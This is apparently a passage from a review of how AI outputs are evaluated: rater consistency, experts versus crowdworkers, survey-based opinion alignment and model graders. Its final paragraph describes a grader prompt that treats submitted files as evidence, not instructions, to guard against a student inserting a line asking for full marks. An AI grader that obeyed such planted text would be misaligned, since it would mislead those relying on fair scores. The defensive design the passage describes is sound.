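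When Lin and colleagues asked their experts to score some proposals again after about three months, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same. The rest moved by one point, more often up than down. This weakens their argument that disagreement reflects real differences in professional judgement, since individual experts often changed their own scores. Lin and colleagues don't say how many scores were repeated, though, and the percentages could come from as few as eight.

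Borgohain and Mariathas had no repeated verdicts to analyse, but they cite research in which pathologists who looked at the same breast biopsy twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time. If the doctors in HealthBench were similarly inconsistent, this could account for much of the unexplained disagreement.

Having experts repeat some of their comparisons wouldn't add much to the cost of a study. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the 400 original three-way rankings took about 320 hours. If each of the five experts had repeated ten of their own, it would have taken about 40 more hours and cost roughly $1,200.

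### Do raters' preferences last?

Raters can be consistent about individual answers without having a general preference for, say, detail over brevity. Testing for a general preference requires many verdicts from each rater. Let *p* be the chance that a rater prefers answer A, and let each *d* record which answer the rater thinks has more of some quality, with 1 for A and −1 for B. Then

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + …,

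where each weight *w* measures how much the rater cares about that quality and *b* is a constant. Researchers can estimate the weights from half of a rater's verdicts and use them to predict the other half. If a rater's own weights predict better than the panel's average weights, the rater has a stable preference.

Cao and colleagues fitted weights like these for 21 model graders. Weights fitted to different halves of one grader's verdicts had a reliability of at least 0.91 for every grader, while weights from different graders had an average correlation of only 0.61, so the graders had stable and distinct preferences. Twenty-three cases are too few to show the same for the human raters.

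Some evidence suggests that human raters have lasting preferences. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) traced disagreement in one set of human labels mainly to stable tendencies of individual raters. Some pairs of raters also consistently agreed or disagreed with each other, which random mistakes wouldn't produce. The news summary raters in Zhang and colleagues' study had fairly stable preferences too.

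### Does discussion bring agreement?

Discussion should resolve a disagreement if one expert missed something, but not if both understand the answers and value different things. Testing this requires keeping the answers the same before and after the discussion. *PHMForge* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents for industrial maintenance, shows why. Two experts rated 30 proposed scenarios and differed by at least two points on seven of them. They reviewed these again after seeing each other's scores, and discussed any remaining disagreements with a third person. They accepted six of the seven, but only after the scenarios had been revised, so either the revisions or the discussion could explain the agreement.

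Hwang and colleagues came closer to a proper test by showing experts 151 cases where the grader had disagreed with them about a passage's relevance, along with the grader's reasons where available. The experts could keep their verdict, switch to the grader's or call the difference subjective. They kept their verdict only 15% to 17% of the time. They more often switched on questions near their field, and more often called the difference subjective on their own questions.

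So experts held few of these verdicts firmly, and those who knew a topic best were less likely to see the disagreement as their own mistake. The difference between the two sets of questions is statistically significant (*p* = 0.004), but the *p*-value overstates the evidence because the 151 cases came from only 20 questions and at most five experts. Experts might also respond differently to a colleague's reasons than to a model's.

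A better test would have two experts judge the same answers separately, read each other's reasons, and then record new verdicts in private. Privacy matters because people sometimes give way to a confident or senior colleague without changing their minds. The researchers could repeat the questions a few weeks later to see whether any new agreement lasted. If the experts can explain each other's reasons and still disagree, it would be better to report both verdicts than to add a third expert, who would create a majority without resolving the difference.

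## Does it matter whether the raters are experts?

Using experts instead of crowdworkers can change which system is rated higher. On some material, the two groups' judgements barely agree, even when the raters within each group agree well with one another.

### Two panels, one set of summaries

The 1,600 news summaries that Haldar and colleagues used come from *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), which collected summaries of each of 100 CNN/DM articles from 16 systems. Three experts and, separately, five crowdworkers scored every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. Two of the experts had written conference papers on summarization, and the third had written a thesis on it. The crowdworkers had good records on at least 10,000 earlier tasks and earned about $12 an hour.

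Three summaries of a story about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover received these average scores:

| Summary | Consistency, experts | Consistency, crowd | Fluency, experts | Fluency, crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Wrong facts, unclear pronouns | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Includes the words "camera camera camera" | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

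Across the whole collection, the correlation between the two panels' average scores was close to zero.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, examined what this does to the apparent quality of a model grader. The grader, Qwen2.5-32B, scored each summary once for each quality, and Narayanan compared the same scores with both panels. These are the correlations:

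| Quality | Grader and experts | Grader and crowd | Experts and crowd | One crowdworker and the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Fluency | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Relevance | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.61 |

This grader would seem fairly good if tested against the experts but useless if tested against the crowd. A better grader wouldn't agree more with the crowd. Narayanan tried six sizes of the model, and the average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded about 0.05. The experts' scores didn't predict the crowd's either.

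The last column shows that the crowdworkers weren't answering at random. But their scores had nothing to do with which system wrote the summary. Narayanan measured this with

η² = variation between the systems' averages / total variation.

With 16 systems and 1,600 summaries, scores unrelated to the systems would give about 15/1,599, or 0.009. The experts' scores gave between 0.18 and 0.34, and the crowd's between 0.006 and 0.012. So although the crowd panel is reliable, its scores can't be used to rank the systems, which is the purpose of the collection. Correcting the scores for rater noise wouldn't reveal the problem, because noise isn't the cause. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) also shows this weakness. When each rater's relevance scores are turned into a ranking of the systems, the experts' rankings agree far better than the crowdworkers' do.

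It is unclear what the crowdworkers were responding to. Narayanan suggests it was the articles, because the crowd's scores vary more between articles than chance would produce. But the article explains at most 16% of the variation in the crowd's average scores, while the crowdworkers' agreement implies that about 83% of that variation is shared judgement. Most of what they agreed on must therefore concern individual summaries. Summary length hardly correlates with their scores, so it isn't the explanation. Another possibility is that the crowd's scores were attached to the wrong summaries of the same article. The crowdworkers would then still agree with one another, but the differences between systems would disappear. Narayanan checked the crowd data by recalculating the crowdworkers' agreement, which wouldn't reveal such a mix-up.

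Narayanan doesn't conclude that the experts were right. The experts also followed a different procedure from the crowd. They rated in two rounds and could see one another's first-round scores during the second. Agreement among the experts (alpha) was only 0.41 in the first round, below the crowd's 0.49, and rose to 0.71 in the second. Seeing colleagues' scores could explain that rise, but not why a model that was given nobody's scores agrees with the experts.

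There is also some evidence that the experts judged consistency more accurately. Several of the systems copy whole sentences from the article, so their summaries are very unlikely to contradict it. The experts gave these systems at least 4.97 out of 5 for consistency and the worst system 3.27, whereas the crowd's consistency scores barely differed between systems.

This evidence comes from one collection, and Narayanan found no other among 13 that would allow the same check on individual items. Other crowds are easier to predict. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers judged how well 900 answers supported people's control over their own decisions. The scores from OpenAI's o3 agreed with the crowd's average at an alpha of 0.58, compared with 0.32 when one crowdworker's scores were set against the average of the others.

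### Different scores, same order

Haldar and colleagues compared the same two panels with two newer graders. They used alpha and took each panel's median score:

| Quality | Experts and crowd | Experts and Gemma 3 | Experts and Qwen 3.5 | One expert and the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Consistency | −0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Fluency | −0.39 | −0.38 | −0.19 | 0.57 |
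| Relevance | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

On three qualities, the graders agreed with the experts far more than the crowd did. Fluency is the exception, probably because the sources used the scale differently. The experts' median was 5 for 86% of the summaries. The graders may have marked summaries down for being all in lower case, because their instructions asked for text without formatting problems. Their scores still put the summaries in a somewhat similar order to the experts' (Kendall's tau of 0.25 and 0.30). A stricter standard lowers alpha but doesn't affect a correlation. That may also be why the crowd's alpha with the experts is negative for consistency and fluency, although Narayanan's correlations for those qualities are about zero.

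The crowdworkers also hardly distinguished between the four qualities. When Haldar and colleagues compared each panel's scores for one quality with its scores for another, alpha averaged 0.45 for the crowd and 0.05 for the experts. The crowdworkers could have scored every quality from a single overall impression, but that impression didn't match the experts' either. Narayanan found a correlation of only 0.07 between the two panels' overall scores.

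### Professional translators and crowdworkers

Machine translation gives better evidence about which panel to trust. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had people re-rate translations from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. They mixed human translations in with the machines' output. Crowdworkers and professional translators scored the translations on the same scale from 0 to 6. A separate group of professionals instead marked each error, and a major error usually counted five times as much as a minor one. These are the ranks of the human translations among the ten in each language:

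| Human translation | WMT's own raters | Crowdworkers | Professionals, same scale | Professionals, marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, first | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, second | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German, heavily paraphrased | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| English, first | no rank | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| English, second | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

The two groups of professionals ranked the translations almost identically, although they were different people using different methods. That makes it more likely that they were measuring real quality. On the shared scale, the crowdworkers put 42 of the 45 pairs of German translations in the same order as the professionals, but only about 27 of the 45 pairs of English ones, which is little better than guessing. The English texts came from Chinese, which was harder to translate, and the crowdworkers' average scores for the top eight were within 0.12 points of one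 another.

Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easier to check, which would explain the paraphrased translation's low rank. But lack of expertise can't be the whole explanation, because WMT's raters for German were researchers and translators, and they ranked it last. For English, WMT's crowdworkers compared each translation with a human reference, so reference bias may also have affected their ratings.

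Most automatic metrics agreed with the professionals' error marking better than WMT's human ratings did. A poor panel of raters can therefore be both less accurate and more expensive than an automatic metric.

The professionals' preference for human translations may not have lasted. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), which used texts from 33 companies, expert raters ranked the official human translations below language models' versions. That result depends on only two raters, because the other 22 people recruited for the expert rating did not finish it.

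### What misleads raters?

A confident tone can hide mistakes. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told models to answer either with authority or cautiously, as if they didn't know the topic. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in each answer. But the instructions could also change how many errors the answers really contained. For example, when asked how to make sloe gin, one model told to be cautious said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described ordinary gin instead. The researchers therefore carefully marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

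Crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was largest for assertive answers. Crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious answers than in answers written with no instruction about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

The crowdworkers were careful enough that, in a related experiment, they gave a lower rating to an answer meant for a different question more than 97% of the time. The researchers weren't specialists in every topic, so their advantage may have come from spending more time on each answer. The researchers also knew what they were testing, which could have influenced their marks.

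Assertiveness correlated with overall quality ratings at 0.68. Some of that correlation may be justified, since correct answers may also tend to be more assertive. But in the related experiment, factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals to answer did, so raters may score a confident mistake higher than an honest refusal.

Newer studies give mixed evidence on whether people favour answers that match the user's beliefs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which they did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested this by rewriting answers to agree with the user. Human raters preferred the rewritten version only about half the time, while model graders preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

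Flattery may work better on the person it is aimed at than on an onlooker. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models and people tried to talk others into choosing a wrong answer. Persuaders who opened with flattery had about 2.5 times the odds of success. A rater usually reads an answer to someone else's question, so ratings could underestimate how much flattery affects users. Length and readability had no detectable effect on persuasion in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), but the longer answers were only 21 words longer, and length and readability changed along with the personal context the researchers added.

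A fluent explanation can also help people find mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) gave people a model's answers to questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. They corrected 27.5% of the model's mistakes when shown only its answers, 47.5% when also shown its explanations, and 36.2% when shown an expert's explanations instead. Even with the model's explanations, they missed more than half of the mistakes, so raters without a reference answer are likely to accept many wrong answers.

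### Comfort and agreement

Lay raters can also miss things that aren't factual errors. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied GPT-5.6's replies to people who had posted about their problems on Reddit. They looked for three kinds of behaviour: soothing the person, reframing the situation, and endorsing the person's own view of what happened and who was to blame. Two raters from a university counselling programme and a group of laypeople judged the same 60 replies. The first two columns give weighted kappa, and the third gives the intraclass correlation, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement:

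| Quality | Two experts | Average lay and average expert rating | Two lay raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soothing | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Reframing | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Endorsing | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Two model graders did better than the lay raters, with kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 against the experts' average.

When both experts found a particular form of endorsement in a reply, a majority of the lay raters found it only 60% of the time. Laypeople also rated replies about equally helpful whether the model was playing a friend or a therapist (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4), though the model endorsed more and reframed less as a friend. Chi and colleagues conclude that helpfulness ratings can miss problems, because a reply can feel supportive while reinforcing a one-sided account of a quarrel.

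The evidence that laypeople are worse than experts at spotting endorsement is weaker than it appears. The 60% comes from 18 of 30 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 75%. The 30 cases were also limited to those both experts had found, and a third expert would probably have missed some of them too. The experts' kappa with each other for endorsement was only 0.40 (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64). The evidence for using experts is stronger for soothing, where they agreed well with each other and noticeably less well with the lay raters.

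Laypeople may have given the friend and the therapist similar helpfulness ratings because they liked both, not because they missed the difference between them. Chi and colleagues didn't measure whether endorsement harms anyone later, so we can't tell whether liking it was a mistake.

### The case for lay raters

Laypeople are the right raters for judging how an answer affects its intended readers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), ten laypeople and five doctors rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The laypeople liked every model about equally, so their ratings were little help in choosing between models. But the ChatGPT answers that doctors rated as more complete and accurate tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, a problem that a panel of doctors alone could have missed.

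Sometimes lay opinion is the standard. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) uses earlier research in which laypeople and legal professionals answered the same questions about contracts, including whether hidden fees were fair and whether the customer had really consented. Most models' answers were closer to the laypeople's. That would be a fault in a legal adviser, but it helps someone check whether judges are right about what ordinary people think.

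Lay raters are also cheaper and easier to find. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) mentions a project that collected 7,000 crowd ratings in a day, and suggests that a reference summary may make the work easier for non-experts. Narrow tasks can help them too. In *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019), crowdworkers only checked whether a summary contained particular pieces of information, and evaluating one system on 20 topics cost $108.

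For some texts, expertise makes little difference. In *Are Experts Needed in Human Evaluation?*, Reiter (2023) recalls a 2009 study of weather forecasts in which lay and expert ratings gave similar results. General users and therapists in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025) both rated models' answers above those of licensed therapists. Their agreement shows that lay raters can replace therapists in judging how clear or encouraging an answer seems, but not that either group can tell whether the advice works.

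Reiter expects lay ratings to become less useful as models improve. In a study of replies that reflect a patient's words back to them, the correlation between lay raters and therapists was 0.74 for GPT-2's replies and 0.44 for GPT-3's. GPT-3's mistakes may have been too subtle for laypeople to notice, but agreement also falls when texts are closer in quality, as it did among the experts who compared research reports. Comparing how well the therapists agreed with one another on each model's replies would help separate the two explanations. Both groups also judged the same therapist-written replies more harshly when they appeared alongside GPT-3's, and the effect was stronger for laypeople. Lay ratings of a model may therefore depend more than expert ratings do on which other models are in the study.

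Researchers who want to use lay raters can first have experts rate a sample of the same answers, then check whether the two panels rank the systems in the same order. The sample needn't be large. In Narayanan's study, a pilot with 100 summaries showed roughly the same gap between the panels as the full set of 1,600.

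## What serves as the reference when a question has no expert answer?

No profession can settle whether a good democracy matters more than a strong economy, so a political scientist's reference answer would be one more opinion. For questions like this, researchers can use the answers of a whole population instead. The reference is a distribution, the share of people who chose each option, and the test is how closely a model's answers match those shares.

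### From survey answers to a similarity score

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic built a test of this kind and tried it on one of the company's models. Their collection, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, mostly about politics or particular countries and regions. Of these, 2,203 come from the Global Attitudes surveys of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 353 from the World Values Survey, which questions at least 1,200 adults in each country.

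The researchers gave the model each question with lettered options and wrote the start of its reply, ending with "my answer would be" and an open bracket, so that the natural continuation was a letter. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each letter, which yielded a full distribution over the options before the model wrote anything.

For each country, they calculated the share of respondents who chose each option. If *p*ᵢ is the model's probability for option *i* and *r*ᵢ is the country's share, the similarity between the model and the country over *n* questions is

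*S* = (1/*n*) Σ [1 − *d*(*p*, *r*)],

where *d* is the Jensen-Shannon distance,

*d*(*p*, *r*) = √[½ Σᵢ *p*ᵢ log₂(*p*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ) + ½ Σᵢ *r*ᵢ log₂(*r*ᵢ/*m*ᵢ)], with *m*ᵢ = (*p*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ)/2.

The distance compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no option in common. A country's average covers only the questions that people there answered, so two countries' scores may come from different questions.

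On the choice between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41.2% of Americans chose it, as did 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians. If everyone else chose a good democracy, the averages *m* for the USA are 0.213 and 0.787, and the two sums are 0.267 and 0.145. Half their total is 0.206, whose square root is 0.45, so the similarity is 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.49 for Turkey and 0.22 for Russia.

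A model that gave each option 50% would score much higher, with a similarity of 0.92 to the USA and 0.70 to Russia, despite favouring neither option. The score therefore depends on how widely a model spreads its probability as well as on which option it favours. Durmus and colleagues point out that training on human feedback, which their model had gone through, tends to concentrate probability on one option.

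The choice of formula matters too. *Mind the Gap* (2026), on public opinion in Asia, uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which leaves out the square root. Other studies use the Wasserstein distance, which with two options is just the gap between the two shares. These are the similarities for the same question:

| Similarity | Model and USA | Model and Russia | Even split and USA | Even split and Russia |
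|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 1 − Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 − Wasserstein distance | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

GlobalOpinionQA is still in use. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses 2,088 of its questions and 131 countries to test models. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses 969 questions and 15 countries in its main comparison, and warns that its values aren't comparable with those from other set-ups.

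### Three experiments from 2023

Durmus and colleagues first asked the model the questions as written. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers thought this was probably because most of the model's training text and human feedback were in English.

They then asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. This made its answers most similar to those of the country named, but sometimes by exaggerating them. For example, when asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, about 31% of Russians called it unacceptable and 42.1% called it acceptable. The model gave "unacceptable" 0.8% when the prompt named no country. When the prompt named Russia, it gave "unacceptable" 73.9% and "acceptable" 0.5%. When asked to answer as a Turk whether most people are better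 off in a free market, the model switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing, although most Turkish respondents agreed.

In the third experiment, they asked the questions in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. The model's answers did not become most similar to those of the languages' speakers. In Turkish, for example, the model answered that people should be free to call publicly for violent protests, while 57% of Turkish respondents thought the government should be able to prevent such calls. When asked in English how a Turk would answer, the model gave the majority answer.

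The researchers chose multiple-choice surveys partly because they could score the answers more objectively than open-ended ones. This design avoids human judgement of what a model writes. They collected ratings only for the translations, which native speakers scored between 4.62 and 4.88 out of 5 on average. They acknowledged that the surveys weren't designed for language models and may not measure the same thing in them as in people.

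### Is the probability of a letter an opinion?

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) found that letter probabilities can misrepresent the information a model has. They told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip. A model told that heads comes up 70% of the time should give "H" a probability of about 0.7, but the probabilities were often far from the stated bias. The models did much better when they wrote out a series of 30 flips or stated the percentages.

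The researchers then tested the same three methods on opinions. The models had to match the answers of groups such as Democrats, women or the people of a given country, on questions from GlobalOpinionQA, an American survey collection and a new survey about which books people would like to read. The score is the total variation distance, half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of shares, so lower is better:

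| Model | Letter probabilities | 30 written answers | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Claude 3 Opus | no figure | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Giving every option the same share would score 0.363. All three models did worse than that when scored on their letter probabilities. GPT-4 did worst, although it was nearly the best when scored on stated percentages. Some of the error in the middle column is unavoidable, because even 30 answers drawn from the true distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

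So the low similarity scores in the 2023 study may partly reflect its method. The order of the countries is probably less affected, since the same overconfidence lowered every country's score, though it would lower scores most where opinion is evenly divided.

However, predicting survey percentages is a different task from giving an opinion. A model that predicts 41% of Americans will choose "a strong economy" could still favour democracy every time a user asks which matters more.

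Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025) repeated the comparison with newer models in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, using stated percentages. They put 144 questions from the World Values Survey to eight models, including GPT-5, and compared the answers with data from 66 countries. Their similarity score uses the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for the order of the options. If a model always answers "agree" and everyone in a country answers "agree strongly", the score on a four-point scale is 0.67. If everyone there answers "disagree strongly", it is 0.33. The Jensen-Shannon formula would give 0 in both cases.

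The pattern across countries had changed little. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was closest to the USA (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and furthest from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788), and it wasn't especially close to China. GPT-5 had the highest average, 0.862.

Liu and colleagues, however, found that asking in a country's own language brought the models' answers closer to that country's in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. The models were newer than the one in the 2023 study, but the researchers also used the survey's official translations and obtained the distribution differently, so it isn't clear which change made translation help. For GPT-5, naming the country still helped more than translating the question, at least in the two countries with detailed results. Its score for China rose from 0.835 to 0.895 when the prompt named the country and to 0.860 when the prompt was in Chinese. Its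 score for Germany rose from 0.883 to 0.913 when the prompt named the country, but fell slightly to 0.880 when the prompt was in German.

### Does the chosen option match what a model writes?

Small changes to a multiple-choice question can change a model's answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average answer often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

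Durmus and colleagues had also shuffled the options and found that their main conclusions held. The two results are compatible because a model's answers can shift noticeably while staying closer to the USA's than to Egypt's, especially over thousands of questions.

Khan and colleagues also tried to make models answer like people from 15 countries. With one prompt, the models' answers were about six times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With an optimised prompt, they were about twice as far. This comparison may be too harsh on the models. GlobalOpinionQA has only totals for each country, so the human answers are presumably averages, which lie close together because they smooth out individual differences. A single Egyptian's answers, like the models', might be further from the Egyptian average than that average is from the Jordanian one.

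The answer options can also create an opinion. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when it had to choose whose lives to save on a four-point scale with no neutral option. When Khan and colleagues added a "no preference" option, it chose that for every pair of countries.

Researchers disagree about how much a forced choice distorts the results. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reviews the dispute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers looked close to random once they corrected for the order and labels of the options. Kabir and colleagues found that models' alignment with particular cultures showed more strongly without fixed options, while Moore and colleagues found models fairly consistent across the two formats. When Didenko and colleagues tested 20 models, changing the role, topic or language moved scores by more than 20% of the scale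 but left the ranking much the same. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than a statement about how traditional or secular a model is. The test doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for free text, because every question had two fixed options.

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, compared formats directly. They gave 35 configurations of open-weight models the same 5,144 situations and had each model rate possible responses, choose between them, and write its own. They then ranked the importance of ten basic values, such as security and self-direction, in each kind of answer. These are the median rank correlations for the configurations with enough usable data:

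| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and forced choices | 0.73 |
| Forced choices and free text | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free text | 0.43 |
| Standard values questionnaire and free text | 0.04 |

In one situation, the model GLM-4.7 rated a response about support and financial advice highest, but in direct comparisons it chose another response every time. Its own answer was mostly about legal options, safety and regaining control.

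The figure of 0.04 is weaker evidence against questionnaires than it looks. It comes from only 14 configurations, and the questionnaire didn't use the same situations, so some of the gap may come from the questions and not the format. The 0.43 is a fairer test of format, but it may still be too low, because Chetvergov and colleagues used automatic scorers to identify values in the free text, and scoring errors reduce correlations. People also found it hard to identify the values, and three annotators who labelled 200 of the answers had a kappa of only 0.415.

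The same study also suggests that fixed options can leave out what a model would have said. When the researchers offered models their own earlier answers alongside the ready-made ones, all 17 configurations with enough data preferred their own. The models may also have favoured their own writing style, so this doesn't prove that the content was missing from the list.

### Turning free text back into survey answers

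Researchers can ask a model a survey question without giving it options, then sort its answers afterwards. In *Survey Response Generation* (2025), a second step checks whether the model's text expresses a preference for exactly one of the survey's options. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to sort answers in this way. Sorting requires the judgement that multiple choice avoids, although deciding which side an answer takes should be easier than deciding how good it is.

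Many answers may not take a side. Didenko and colleagues mention an earlier spot check in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 were balanced. Suppose a model recommends democracy in 10 answers out of 100 and discusses both sides in the other 90. Dropping the balanced answers would make the rest look unanimous, while dividing them equally between the options would give a split of 55 to 45. It would be better to report balanced answers as a separate category.

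*LLM-GLOBE* (2024) concludes that free text gives a more valid picture of a model's values than closed questions do, partly because the free-text results look more plausible next to a 2004 survey of national cultures. This is weak evidence, since a model's values needn't resemble any country's. The survey respondents also had to pick from a list, and some would surely have written "it depends" if they could. A better test would have people answer the same questions in free text. Raters who didn't know which answers came from a model could sort both sets into categories, and researchers could compare the share of answers in each category.

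### What a country's average hides

In the democracy question, 41.2% is the figure for the USA as a whole, and perhaps few groups within the country split in that proportion. Durmus and colleagues recognised that averaging hides disagreement within a country. Their formula also counts each respondent equally, whereas *Mind the Gap* uses demographic weights to make the shares more representative of the population. A weighted average still doesn't show which groups disagree with each other.

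Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, measured this problem among more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On a values questionnaire, demographic groups within a culture differed by an average of 0.306, compared with 0.354 between cultures. A model that perfectly matched a country's average could therefore be nearly as far from some groups in that country as from another country.

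The same people also ranked the values that mattered to them in concrete situations, such as family disputes. Their questionnaire answers predicted which of two values they would put first only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A language model had converted the values they named into the questionnaire's categories, and mistakes at that step would push the result towards 50%. But priorities also changed with the topic. People put conformity ahead of self-direction on questions of law and rights, but favoured self-direction by about three to one on personal life choices. So people's general answers are a poor guide to their specific ones, and people as well as models show a gap between questionnaires and free text.

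*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) argues that survey statistics are the wrong way to assess whether a model fits a culture, and contrasts them with questions that have agreed answers. Such questions can cover customs and etiquette, but not whether democracy matters more than the economy, because people disagree about the answer.

Matching a distribution isn't necessarily desirable either. A model could match the American figures by telling 41% of users that a strong economy matters more and the rest that a good democracy does. Most users would probably learn more from an answer that explained both views. Durmus and colleagues say they wanted to measure which opinions a model over- or under-represents, without prescribing the right balance.

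### Asking people to rate the answers

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) collects human ratings of free-text answers without using any reference answer. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Participants chose the topics, but the researchers asked them to include some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. Up to four models answered each opening message, in 50 words or fewer. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and received no instructions about what makes an answer good.

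Each person's own standard replaces the expert's answer. Because the collection records who gave each rating, researchers can compare groups instead of averaging everyone together. But participants wrote their own questions, so different people hardly ever rated the same answer, and researchers can't calculate the inter-rater agreement that expert panels report. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people.

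People can rate an answer highly without sharing its values. Yao and colleagues used a language model to classify the written feedback from PRISM's conversations about values and controversies. Participants cited agreement with their values in only 11.4% of the feedback, compared with 55.7% for helpfulness and 29.5% for factual accuracy. People don't always state their reasons, so values may have mattered more often than that. But if values had been the main influence, participants should have mentioned them most when the preferred and rejected answers differed most in values, and they didn't.

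Participants can also choose only from what the models offer. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every model gives a secular reply, the ratings can't show that anyone wanted a religious one.

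Researchers asked 15,000 people in the USA, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between replies written to express different values. They then had 21 models answer the same everyday requests freely, and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. People within each country varied widely, while the models' answers in English nearly all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people's preferences scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest model scores. GPT-4o agreed with the researchers' own labels 80% to 91% of the time, so the 41% figure is uncertain, but its mistakes are unlikely to explain such a consistent lean.

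When researchers drew four answers separately from a model, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. They raised the figure to 60% by changing the prompt to ask for four answers that represented diverse values.

Yao and colleagues had participants write the answers themselves. Each person chose and ranked the values that mattered in a situation, then wrote a reply based on them. This gives researchers a reference answer from someone who knows the community, and the ranking adds information that the reply alone may not convey. A model grader rated 95.3% of the replies as fitting the values the writer had chosen, but only about 34.9% as clearly following the writer's order of priority. When the researchers swapped the top two values, these figures fell to 84.5% and 12.5%.

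## How closely do model graders match expert raters?

A model grader produced the last of those percentages, and model graders also score many tests of free-text answers. Model graders come close to experts when they check one specific point at a time. They are less reliable when they judge overall quality, and some rank answers sensibly but score them all far lower than people do.

### How a grader works

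A grader's prompt usually contains the question, the answer and instructions for scoring. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (Alexander, 2026) prints a complete prompt for marking projects. The prompt includes the assignment, a rubric, the project's files and a record of whether the code ran. The grader has to cite evidence for each score and explain each lost mark, but a separate program adds up the points. Alexander also instructs the grader to treat everything in the project as evidence, not as instructions, because a student could otherwise insert a line asking for full marks.

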